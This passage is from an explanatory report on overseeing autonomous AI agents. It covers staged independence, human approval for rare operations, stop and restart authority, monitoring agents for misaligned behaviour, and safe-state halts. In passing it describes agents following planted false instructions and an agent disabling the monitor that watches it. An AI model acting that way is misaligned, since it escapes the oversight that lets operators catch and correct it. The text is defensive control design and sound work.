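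A company should stop requiring human approval for an operation once the evidence justifies it. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. They suggest that several agents could check one another's work when the stakes are moderate, and that a person should also approve it when the stakes are high. A company could start with cluster restarts, where it can compare the agent's record with that of its human reviewers.

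Evidence will accumulate much more slowly for rare operations. To be reasonably confident that an error rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million operations without an error. Agents may restart that many replicas across a large platform, but no company individually selects three million encryption keys for deletion. Success at frequent, easy operations is weak evidence about rare ones. Similarly, OpenAI's models scored very differently on two tests of whether they preserved a user's work.

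A second person is useful even if the agent is reliable. An agent that makes no mistakes of its own can still act for a thief who has stolen an employee's login, or follow a false instruction that looks genuine. Copies of one model may also share a fault. If a thousand companies use the same agent, one unusual error message could cause the same mistake at all of them on the same day, whereas a thousand human administrators would probably respond in different ways.

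Some requests also depend on a decision the company has not made. An agent may correctly identify an old customer database and still not know whether the company wants to keep it for a possible lawsuit. The agent can ask, but someone responsible for the data has to answer.

For these reasons, the middle class of operations is likely to shrink as agents improve, while the human-only class should change slowly. Keeping the human-only class is little burden, because its operations are rare and seldom urgent. A better agent would also make the approvers' work easier by finding out what depends on a key before asking two people to delete it.

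### Stopping and starting agents

Stopping an agent should require less authority than starting one. Stopping a well-behaved agent delays its task, while starting a harmful one, or letting it continue, may do permanent damage. Waiting for permission also matters more when stopping an agent than when starting one. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute, so a five-minute wait for permission to stop it would have let it delete roughly 190 more.

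Any engineer who sees an agent doing something strange should therefore be able to stop it, without owning the task or proving that something is wrong. An automatic monitor should be able to stop it too. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and they want agents to stop and consult a person by default when uncertain. Staff might turn off a monitor that raises many false alarms, so its owners have to measure how often it is wrong.

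Restarting a stopped agent should require a person with authority over the task and the systems the agent can reach. OpenAI follows this pattern in a service that monitors agents built on its models for behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Its *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry a stopped task automatically. Before a restart, the responsible person should compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it made. OpenAI's API has no general way to resume the stopped conversation.

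That review is necessary because stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem. An agent that restarts automatically might also repeat the action or build on a half-finished change. If it was moving records between two databases, someone has to check which records are in each database before the work continues.

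A stop that is too abrupt can itself do damage. A stop should prevent new commands, cancel the tokens of the agent and any helpers, and let the database finish or reverse the change in progress. It should not shut down the servers the agent was working on. If the agent controls equipment, the stop has to hand control to a person or to a system that keeps the plant in its safe state. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires that people can bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state.

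The right to stop agents should not extend to agents that monitor others. Stopping one of those turns off a safeguard, so it should need approval from two people, like any other request to turn off monitoring. Otherwise, an agent with permission to stop others could begin by stopping the one that monitors it.
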